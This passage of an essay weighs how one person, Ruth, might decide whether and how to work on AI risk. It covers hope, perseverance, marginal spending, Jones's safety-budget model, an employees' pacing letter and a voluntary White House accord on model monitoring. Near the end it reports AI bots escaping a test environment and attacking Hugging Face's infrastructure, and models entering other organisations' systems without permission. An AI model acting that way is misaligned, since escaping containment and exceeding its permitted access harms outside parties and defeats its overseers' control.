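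He compares this with precaution. If a builder agrees to renovate a house for $100,000, a sensible owner plans the furniture and everything else as if the bill will be $110,000. The owner may still believe the builder's figure, but sets that belief aside when making decisions because going over budget would be so bad. A hopeful person also sets a belief aside, but assumes a better outcome rather than a worse one, to avoid despair. Both gain stability. The owner doesn't redo the plans every time the price of timber changes, and the hopeful person doesn't give up with each piece of bad news.

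Pettit argues that many people find a 10 percent chance of success so depressing that they put in less effort, which makes the chance smaller still. Hope of this kind lets them "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". A perfectly unemotional agent could act on the true odds without it. Pettit denies that such hope is self-deception, because hopeful people can say openly what they think the odds are, just as the owner can say that the builder is probably right. But he allows that they may refuse to listen to a list of discouraging facts, because their hope might not survive it.

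That refusal does little harm to a patient with only one treatment available, but Ruth has a choice of plans, and the best one depends on the facts she would be refusing to hear. Suppose she could spend her evenings campaigning for a strict licensing law, worth 100 units of good if it passes, or for a modest rule that makes companies report accidents, worth 30. The law has a 10 percent chance of passing and the rule has a 60 percent chance, so the expected value is 10 for the law and 18 for the rule. If she keeps her spirits up by acting as if the law had an even chance, its expected value will seem to be 50. She will choose the law and give up nearly half the good she could have expected to do.

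She would do better to choose based on the true odds and start hoping afterwards. If she picks the reporting rule and discouragement would cut its chance of success from 60 percent to 40, hope is worth 6 units to her and can't distort the choice, because she has already made it. This fits Pettit's comparison of hope with planning, in which a person settles on something and doesn't reopen the question without new evidence. She should still set dates, perhaps every six months, to reopen it and hear the discouraging facts in full.

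Ruth also has to be careful about what she hopes for. If she acted as if AI would probably turn out well, she would have less reason to campaign, much as a homeowner who acts as if there will never be a fire has no reason to buy insurance. She can combine Pettit's two attitudes by being hopeful about the campaign, acting as if it has a good chance, and cautious about AI, acting as if the danger is at least as large as she thinks.

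### How slowly to give up

Most successful novelists are rejected before they are published, but so are far more people who never get published. A rejection is therefore real evidence that a writer will fail, and a writer who carries on seems to be ignoring it. In *Grit*, Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019) argue that perseverance can still be rational. They argue that people often abandon long projects because they stop expecting their efforts to succeed, and that willpower can't fix this. They also point out that someone who switched as soon as another option had a higher expected value would seldom finish anything difficult, since most difficult projects look bad at some point.

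Refusing to reconsider would solve that problem, but quitting is often right, and a runner who never times herself can't find out what to improve. On Morton and Paul's view, people with grit look at the evidence but need more of it than an impartial observer would before they lower their expectations. This can be rational because the same evidence often supports more than one reasonable conclusion. Within that range, people may reason in the way that helps them finish what they start.

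A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a researcher is 40 percent confident that a method for detecting lies by AI models will work, and should drop it once her confidence falls below 10 percent. An impartial observer thinks each failed experiment is twice as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. The researcher puts the ratio at 1.5 because she knows how many other things can make an experiment fail. After three failures, the observer's confidence is 8 percent and he would stop. The researcher's is 16 percent, and she continues until the fifth failure, when hers also falls to 8 percent. If nobody can say whether 1.5 or 2 is closer to the truth, neither is unreasonable. If she treated failures as no evidence, she would never stop, and Morton and Paul would call that delusional.

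They add that grit suits some circumstances better than others. People who are poor or face severe discrimination may do better to respond quickly to bad news, because being wrong for long would hurt them more. A researcher whose six-month grant is running out has more reason to look elsewhere after a third failure than one with a permanent post. Barak's young critic could likewise object that advice to keep calm and carry on suits some people better than others.

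*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a problem about whether Morton and Paul's account is consistent before and after someone commits. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to join the lie-detection project when the third experiment fails. On their account, she should reason like the observer and stay away, but if she had joined the day before, she could reason like the researcher and stay. The experiment and her grounds for interpreting it are the same in both cases. Having joined might give her other reasons to stay, such as her training or the colleagues who rely on her, but those affect the value of staying, not how likely the method is to work.

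Grit is also worse for other people in safety work than in fiction writing. A stubborn novelist mostly wastes her own time, whereas a researcher spends money that a funder could have given to somebody else. If another method has a 12 percent chance of working and would be equally useful, the funder should switch to it according to the observer's estimate, but not according to the researcher's. The researcher can lose confidence as slowly as she likes in private, provided she tells the funder what an impartial observer would think. A field may benefit from having a few stubborn people on different problems, but the funder should decide how many to pay for.

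Catherine Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, describes how people can persevere without changing their estimate of the odds. In one example, two writers have each been rejected six times. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, yet one quits and the other, who is hopeful, keeps going. Rioux thinks both can be rational. The hopeful writer pays more attention to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is, so he cares more about choosing something that might go very well than something that will very probably go fairly well.

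Rioux draws on a theory of risk by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In the simplest case, where failure is worth nothing, the value of an option is

value = r(p) × V

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth, and *r* is a function expressing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. Someone who likes long shots might use the square root of *p*, so that a 4 percent chance counts as 20 percent. For that person, a 4 percent chance of 100 units is worth 20, while a 90 percent chance of 10 units is worth only about 9.5. By ordinary expected value, the first option is worth 4 and the second is worth 9.

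This has the advantage that nobody needs to deceive themselves or a funder about the odds. But a preference for long shots is easier to defend when people risk only their own interests. If the units are other people's lives, the hopeful person would choose a plan that saves fewer than half as many on average as the alternative, because of a preference those people may not share. The rational agent in Ruth's expected-value calculations would not do this. Rioux's account therefore gives Ruth more freedom in choosing her own career than in advising others.

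### Dying with dignity and playing to win

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The announcement was a joke, but most of the essay was serious. He had come to think that humanity would almost certainly fail to control advanced AI. At such odds, he wrote, doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", which gives people little reason to carry on. He suggested that they aim to raise humanity's log-odds of survival instead, and he called each unit of improvement a bit of dignity:

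log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the chance of survival. A gain of one bit means the odds have doubled. If a project raises the chance from 1 percent to 2 percent, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:49, slightly more than double, so the gain is 1.01 bits.

| Chance of survival | Gain in log-odds | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 percent | 1.01 bits | 80 million |
| 50 to 51 percent | 0.06 bits | 80 million |
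| 50 to 67 percent | 1 bit | 1.3 billion |

The changes in the first two rows save the same number of lives, but the first counts for far more on the log-odds scale. This lets a pessimist see progress where they would otherwise see only a number near zero. The timing of effort might also matter, because a one-bit improvement in the odds saves many more lives near even odds than at 1 percent. Yudkowsky said he had deliberately worked himself to partial burnout when the chances seemed nearer to 50 percent, but by 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

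Log-odds can mislead someone who uses them to choose between gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent. One plan is sure to raise it to 2 percent. Another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 30 percent and otherwise does nothing. The second plan gives humanity a 3.9 percent chance, nearly twice that of the first. But going from 1 to 30 percent is a gain of about 5.4 bits, and a tenth of that is 0.54, less than the first plan's gain of about 1 bit. Someone who averaged the bits would therefore choose the first plan. Calculating the overall chance of survival before converting it to log-odds avoids this mistake and gives the second plan a gain of about 2 bits.

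The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal but finds the wording depressing because it reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will nearly always lose. A good player works out which cards, called "outs", could still turn the game around and plays as if one of them is coming, knowing that it probably isn't.

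Ladish says that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs. He seems to be right, since both would rank projects by how much they improve humanity's chances. But Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" may lead people to settle for having tried, while Ladish's "playing to your outs" may lead them to assume away whatever makes their plan hopeless, on the grounds that everyone will die anyway if the assumption is false.

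Yudkowsky had warned against that habit in his essay. He thought people could get away with one comfortable assumption at most, and those who make one tend to make another when they get more bad news. A plan that needs five things to happen, each with a one-in-five chance, has about a one-in-3,000 chance of working. Ladish shares the worry, and tells people who can't see any outs to look for some rather than settle for the first clever scheme they think of. But he thinks that because work has to start somewhere, it's legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan while the other parts still look unlikely.

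Rodriguez does something similar. She told Greenberg that she feels sad about the possible worlds in which nothing could have helped, then acts as if she lives in one where her work could make a difference. This is a sound way to choose between safety projects. If humanity is doomed or safe whatever Ruth does, all her projects have the same effect on its survival, so those cases don't affect the comparison. But the chance that nothing will help is still relevant to Ruth's other decisions, such as how much time to spend with her parents and what to tell a politician who asks whether the plan will work.

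Nobody seems to know which phrase keeps more people working. Ladish accepts that Yudkowsky's phrase may suit some people, and Greenberg's example of a good model is a patient who is probably dying, which is close to the image that put Ladish off. Ruth may as well use whichever phrase helps her, since the calculation is the same with either.

### What is known about people in the field

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on AI, animal welfare and other large problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. The typical respondent reported six kinds of psychological difficulty related to the work. Of those who answered, 52 percent said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

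| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68 percent |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60 percent |
| Burnout | 59 percent |
| Guilt | 56 percent |
| Anxiety or worry | 54 percent |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32 percent |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29 percent |
| Difficulties in relationships | 28 percent |
| Fear of death | 22 percent |

Few of them appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Fear of death came last on this list, far behind guilt and trouble switching off. Losing the fear of extinction would not solve most of the problems this group reported. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, the feeling of having done enough "almost never arrives", which is probably familiar to many doctors and charity workers too.

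Some respondents said they became less anxious once they started doing something about the problem. A couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg connected this with behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule activities they used to value, without waiting to feel like doing them. These reports are encouraging for Ruth, but people whose anxiety got worse after they started may have left the work before the survey.

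Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a common pattern in which newcomers may first feel a thrill at having found something important, as Rodriguez remembers feeling herself. Some then slip into a constant low-level sense of emergency, alternate between frantic work and collapse, and may end up thinking that nothing they do matters. Clients also struggle with relatives who think they are alarmist.

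This evidence is weak. With about 80 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points on a figure such as 54 percent. This sample wasn't random, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Some worked on factory farming, which can be distressing for different reasons. Therapists see only people who seek therapy and can get it. The evidence largely leaves out volunteers who campaign in their spare time and people who were too discouraged to begin.

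The survey also had no comparison group. If 59 percent of the staff at Ruth's hospital reported some burnout too, she would have no evidence from the survey that burnout is more common in AI work. For that, she would need to follow people from the time they entered the field, ask the same questions of similar people in other demanding jobs, and trace those who left.

Public departures fill only a little of the gap. Coxon and Hinton said they left their companies because of the danger, not because they were exhausted. People who quit from exhaustion rarely issue a statement, so resignations with stated reasons probably over-represent protest. Yudkowsky and Soares stayed at MIRI but gave up much of their own research for a different reason. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and later neither of them knew of a new direction promising enough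 to pursue, so they may well have been right to stop. Morton and Paul describe this kind of quitting, in which people still value the goal but no longer expect their approach to reach it.

### What else keeps people working

Greenberg distinguishes "dirty fuel", such as guilt and harsh self-criticism, from "clean fuel", such as enthusiasm or the pleasure of working with others. He credits the distinction to Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel often works for a while, and people are afraid to give it up because it is how they have always got things done. Greenberg suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. Clean fuel is easier on the person but doesn't necessarily lead to better choices, since every motive gives people some reason to favour one kind of work over another.

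Interest in the research may be the most reliable motive, since a person who enjoys a problem can work on it for years without much encouragement. But people motivated by interest tend to choose problems they find interesting, which may not be the most useful ones. A researcher who loves mathematics is likely to conclude that AI safety needs mathematics, while few people will conclude that it needs them to check whether companies have followed their own procedures. If that checking is more useful, it may go undone while several capable people compete to do the mathematics.

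The desire for status can distort both how hard people work and what they work on. Rodriguez admitted that she wants her manager and others to admire how hard she works, though she usually tells herself she does it for the results. Greenberg warned that a community can unintentionally start competing over who can push themselves hardest, which leaves people tired. New ideas also attract admiration more readily than careful checks of old ones. Greenberg admitted that he likes to feel special, and described three people knocking one another over in their hurry to be the one who rescues a drowning child.

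Pay can bias people's beliefs in either direction. Someone on a large salary at an AI company has a financial reason to believe that safety work inside companies matters most. Barak's critic described people in the opposite position, who lose security and prestige by refusing to work on capabilities. They have a reason to believe that the companies are beyond help, because otherwise their sacrifice was a mistake. Ruth should discount both views a little, without assuming that either is wrong.

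Being among like-minded people can make it hard to change one's mind. According to the therapists, some clients can no longer relate well to close friends because they disagree about how soon superintelligent AI will arrive or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company such as OpenAI. A person who might lose friends by reaching a conclusion they reject isn't free to follow the evidence. Agreement within such a group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that shared alarm is.

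These effects are plausible, but the evidence is mostly what people say about themselves, and few people can say exactly why they chose a job. Suppose Ruth gets two offers. A famous company would pay her well to study how models reason, and a small group would pay her less to test hospitals' plans for a large AI failure. She could ask a friend who knows the field and has no stake in the choice to rank the jobs by usefulness, without telling the friend the salaries or which job she prefers. She may still take the better-paid job because she has a mortgage and would enjoy the work. She should then give those reasons for her choice, and not conclude that studying how models reason must be what the world needs most.

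## Whether one person's work matters against spending on this scale

Whichever job Ruth takes, a colleague may tell her that it won't make any difference. Nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion this year, and Ruth can offer a few thousand dollars or forty hours a week. The colleague may argue that her effort is negligible by comparison, so her belief about the danger gives her no reason to act. Unlike the critics of fear, the colleague can argue this while accepting everything Ruth thinks about AI.

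Ruth needs to know the marginal value of her effort, which is the good that one more unit of it would do, given what is already being spent on the same work. She can't learn this from the fact that a $1,000 gift is about a billionth of $957 billion. Tobacco companies spend far more on selling cigarettes than a doctor spends on helping one patient to quit, but that doesn't make quitting any less good for the patient's health.

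### What the next dollar does

People usually do the most promising work first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. A common way to model this is with a logarithm. If *x* is the total effort that goes into safety work, the good it does is

good done = k ln(x)

where *k* measures how much the work responds to extra effort. Every doubling of *x* then adds the same amount, about 0.69*k*, whether the field goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of the next unit is the slope of this curve:

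marginal value = k / x

The companies' spending does not appear in the formula, because *x* counts only safety work. Other donors matter much more. If philanthropic money for safety rises from $0.55 billion in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, as forecast, Ruth's $1,000 would do about 31 percent (0.55/1.8) as much good as it would have done in 2025.

The true fall is probably smaller, since those totals leave out what companies and governments spend on safety. If that came to another $1 billion in each year, a dollar would keep about 55 percent of its value. The supply of money may also have grown faster than the supply of people. In that case Ruth's time has lost less of its value than her donations have, which is a reason to prefer changing jobs to giving.

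Nobody has measured how much risk safety work removes at each level of spending. A logarithm can't be right at every level, because with enough spending it would imply that safety work removes more risk than exists. Some work also has rising returns for a while. For example, a campaign that is two votes short of passing a law has achieved little, and winning those two votes would achieve more than winning all the earlier ones.

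### How the companies' spending could matter

Safety work prevents a catastrophe only if somebody builds a dangerous system, so company spending may make Ruth's work more valuable by making such a system more likely. When Owen learned about the investment, he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years from 10 percent to 14. On that estimate, work that makes AGI safer, including Ruth's, is worth 40 percent more than before.

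Spending can also lower *k*. Companies may hire away the best safety researchers, or release new models so fast that research on the old ones is out of date before anyone can use it. Lobbying is the clearest case. Suppose a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent lobbying on it. If supporters spend $10 million and opponents $90 million, another million from supporters raises the chance from 10 percent to about 10.9. If opponents spend $990 million, the same million raises it from 1 percent to about 1.1, roughly a ninth of the gain. In this case the other side's budget does reduce what Ruth can achieve. But most of the $957 billion goes on chips and buildings rather than lobbying.

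Her effort would be futile if *k* were zero. That would be the case if the investment had already settled the outcome, for example because companies were bound to release their systems whatever the tests found, or if nobody used the results of safety research. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a company will adopt a method, the method is worth a tenth as much as it would be if adoption were certain.

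Safety work can do harm if it speeds up capabilities. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. Suppose such a technique lowers Owen's estimate of the chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe from 20 percent to 19, but raises his estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years from 14 percent to 15. His estimate of the overall risk then rises slightly, from 2.8 percent to 2.85.

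All of these are claims about particular kinds of work, and anyone who argues that the work is futile has to show that at least one of them is true. Ruth can check whether they are true of each of her job offers. If the small group finds that a hospital's plan for an AI failure doesn't work, the hospital can fix it, however much Microsoft spends. If she studies how models reason, the effect of her work depends more on whether the company would delay a release because of what she found.

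### How much a whole society should spend

Economists can ask the same question about a country. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. Each person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI may kill everyone, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. People choose *x* to get the largest value of

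u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what a person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by what survival is worth. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

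s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of life in years of consumption)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with figures he considers cautious, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. Policymakers value a life at $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which is almost the same as the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk.

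The full model gives much larger answers. Under the baseline assumptions, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and people care only about themselves, not about future generations. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. This is far above 1.8 percent mainly because the elasticity comes out at about 0.275 instead of 0.01.

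| Case | Best safety budget, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3 percent |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 percent |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5 percent |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The average best budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Roughly, people should spend nothing if

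(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years of spending) × (willingness to pay) < 1

Willingness to pay is how much people would give, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. The baseline value is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

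This March 2025 draft seems to contain a mistake. Someone with an average American's share of GDP, $85,000, who paid 15.8 percent of it every year for ten years would pay about $134,000. That would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so no selfish person should accept the trade. The error comes from the "years of spending" factor in the condition above. Ten years of spending buy about ten times as much safety as one year but also cost ten times as much, and the model counts only the added benefit. Without that factor, the baseline product is 0.3 and the best budget is zero.

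The figures are correct if the risk is ten times as large. At Ruth's 10 percent, the same $134,000 would lower the risk to 6.7 percent, a reduction worth about $330,000, and 15.8 percent is the best budget. The simpler estimate needs the same correction. If the risk is 1 percent, the right total for the whole decade is 1.8 percent of GDP, or 0.18 percent a year. Spending 1.8 percent every year is about right if the risk is 10 percent.

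Actual spending is far below even the lower figure. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so 0.18 percent is $52 billion a year, about 29 times what philanthropic funders plan to give to AI safety in 2026. For a risk of 10 percent, the simple estimate is $520 billion a year, more than half of the nine companies' capital expenditure.

The pseudonymous forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compared Jones's original range with an estimate of just over $100 million for 2024, and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. That multiple of 3,000 to 15,000 is out of date because giving has grown so much. The field also couldn't absorb such sums soon. Divided among its roughly 1,100 full-time staff, $520 billion would be more than $470 million each.

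### Why the best national budget doesn't settle what Ruth should do

In Jones's model everyone pays together. If Ruth alone gave $134,000, the reduction in her own risk would be worth less than a cent to her. A selfish person who accepted the model would vote for a tax that made everyone pay, but would give nothing voluntarily. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on people outside the companies, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. His result supports such policies more directly than it supports private giving.

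Ruth isn't selfish, but she has alternatives that a finance ministry would ignore. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that the best health charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life that justifies Jones's budgets. The poster replied that the paper was meant to persuade policymakers, who value their own citizens' lives at the official rate. Both are right. In the baseline model with a 10 percent risk, the first dollars spent on safety would save an American life for about $2.5 million, which is a bargain for the American government. If lives worldwide are counted, the cost falls to about $100,000 per life, so a donor who cared equally about all lives would save 20 times as many through the health charities.

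That comparison depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones had to guess. The logarithmic curve can give quite different answers.

| Assumption about safety spending | Cost per expected life saved, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Doubling this year's $1.8 billion would cut the risk by 1 percentage point | $16 |
| Doubling it would cut the risk by 1 in 32,000 | $5,000 |
| Jones's baseline curve, with a risk of 10 percent | about $100,000 |

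A donor has to decide which row is closest to the truth. Ruth could judge that better from what particular groups have achieved with their last few grants than from the companies' capital expenditure, which is little help.

### A career that changes the odds by one in ten million

Suppose that over a working lifetime, a field of 2,000 people lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each person lowers it by one in 200,000. Ruth would be joining late and without experience, so suppose she does only a fiftieth as much and lowers the risk by one in ten million. With 8 billion lives at stake, her career saves 8 billion ÷ 10 million, or 800 lives in expectation.

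If she stayed at the hospital and gave $10,000 a year to a health charity for 40 years, she would save about 80. The safety career is better by a factor of ten, and the two would be equal if she lowered the risk by one in 100 million. She should also ask who would get the job if she turned it down. If the next candidate would do 90 percent as well, then Ruth adds only the remaining tenth, which is again 80 lives. (The other candidate would presumably do something useful elsewhere, so even that is too simple.)

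Many people distrust this kind of reasoning. Ruth would have only a one in ten million chance of affecting whether humanity survives, and it seems odd to build a life around so small a chance. Worse, anyone who always follows expected value is easy to exploit. A stranger could ask her for $100 and promise to save a trillion lives by magic. Even if she thought there was only a one in a billion chance he was telling the truth, the expected gain would be 1,000 lives, so she would have to pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, and one in ten million may well fall below it.

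But people act on chances that small all the time. The American midterm elections were the day after Ruth's Monday. Suppose she was voting in a Senate race with 5 million voters, in which the winning margin was equally likely to be anything up to 250,000 votes either way. Her vote had about a one-in-500,000 chance of deciding the race. If there was a one-in-20 chance that this seat would decide which party controlled the Senate, her vote had a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding that. If the better party's control was worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, her vote had an expected value to the country of $3,400, which is a good return on an hour of her time.

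If it were right to ignore such small chances, every voter should stay at home, though together voters are certain to decide the result. The right choice would also depend on whether people were considered together or one at a time. If two thousand people each lower the risk by one in ten million, together they lower it by one in 5,000, which saves 1.6 million lives in expectation. A funder deciding whether to support all of them would have to take that seriously, while each of them, deciding alone, should ignore their own contribution.

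The comparison with voting has a limit. Somebody is sure to win an election, and everyone knows how the votes will be counted, but the whole effort on AI risk might be worthless. The reply therefore works only if Ruth's chance of making a difference is small because she shares the work with many others. It doesn't apply to a project that would probably fail even if everyone joined. The stranger's offer is an example, since he would save nobody even if a million people paid him.

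A more practical problem is that nobody can tell by introspection whether a career will lower the risk by one in ten million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, Ruth would save 8 lives and should stay at the hospital and donate. She can make her guess less arbitrary by building it up from steps she knows something about, such as how often the group's tests find a serious fault and how often a hospital then fixes it. Small odds may also discourage her, but that doesn't change what the work is worth.

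### What the employees' letter asked for

If one person's chance of making a difference comes from taking part in a joint effort, it matters whether joint efforts on AI have changed anything. The largest recent one among people who build AI began on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

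The statement warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Boaz Barak, who had told anxious readers that they would be OK.

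The case for a joint statement rests on competition. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so a researcher who privately wants a slower pace may see no point in saying so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A thousand employees with the same worry can't coordinate until they find out about one another. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

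Some critics suspected the signatories of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors, or of exaggerating the power of their own products. Robert O'Callahan, who signed, replied that the people he knew on the list were sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he guessed that such suspicions come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if insiders really thought the situation was this serious. He may be right about some critics, but like them he is explaining a belief by its motive, which doesn't show that the critics are wrong.

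Others objected to the content. Mowshowitz strongly supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but wanted to go somewhat further. The policy researchers Fist and Khan asked what "pacing" would mean. The statement doesn't specify whether a government would delay releases, limit the computing power used for automated research, or do something else.

After Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the companies could do so themselves and should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks preferred product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to official approval. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could survive and pay for, but little reason to avoid a catastrophe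 that would leave nobody to sue them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor is to assess it independently, and a board committee is to receive reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according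 to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models, take on an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
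| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor didn't report until 2028.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight goes. The News International reports in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) that the accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Sacks answered that existing laws would punish negligent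 companies, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Khanna's change would deal with the main weakness. Companies hire and pay their financial auditors too, but listed companies must by law publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false ones. An AI auditor whose findings go only to the board has much less power to make a company act on them.

It is hard to say how much the employees' letter contributed to the accord. The accord came two months later, and Amodei signed both, but any one of several other developments might have been enough to bring the companies to the White House. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's bots escaped from a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission.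 Coxon resigned in early September, and later that month a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. An election was also five weeks away.

The accord is also narrower than what the signatories asked for. It is an American agreement about each company's internal controls, and they wanted an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. The accord may make accidents less likely, and it gives outsiders some dates to hold companies to, but it would not stop any company from automating its research as fast as it can.

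But even a small effect could justify the effort of signing. Suppose the letter raised the chance of an international agreement on pacing by one percentage point, and that an agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Together, the first 1,134 signatories would then have lowered the risk by one in 10,000, or about one in 11 million each. That is about 700 lives saved in expectation per signatory, for a few minutes' work. The average overstates the effect of the last person to sign, who probably added very little, and understates that of the organisers, without whom there would have been no letter.

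Ruth couldn't sign, because she doesn't work for an AI company. She can still write to her representative and ask that AI auditors report to a federal agency, as Khanna proposes. The letter would take about half an hour, and whether it helped would depend mostly on how many other constituents wrote and how close the vote was.

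## What experiments show about fear and action

Valentine would expect fear to make it harder for Ruth to write her letter, whereas sam started a campaign group after an evening of terror. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied which reaction is more common, mostly with messages about smoking, cancer, HIV and other threats to health. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. Health organisations still disagree about using fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

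### Threat first, then efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes two judgements people make when something frightens them. They first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning both whether a response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

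What they do next depends on which judgement is stronger. People who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, which Witte called danger control. People who feel threatened but see no way to deal with the danger try to get rid of the fear instead, which she called fear control. They may avoid the subject, deny the risk or get angry with whoever brought it up. For example, a smoker who doubts that he can quit might play down the risk by mentioning a grandmother who smoked two packs a day for forty years.

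| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | Action against the danger | Denial, avoidance or anger |
| **Low threat** | Little response | Little response |

Ruth's letter is easy to write, so her self-efficacy is high, but she may doubt that one letter makes any difference. With the job testing hospitals' plans, she may see how the tests would help but doubt that she would be good at them. If either doubt is strong enough, the model predicts that she will try to relieve her fear, perhaps by looking for a reassuring forecast.

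The model makes the claim that fear paralyses people testable, because it specifies when that should happen. In its simplest form:

effect of more threat on action = a + b × efficacy

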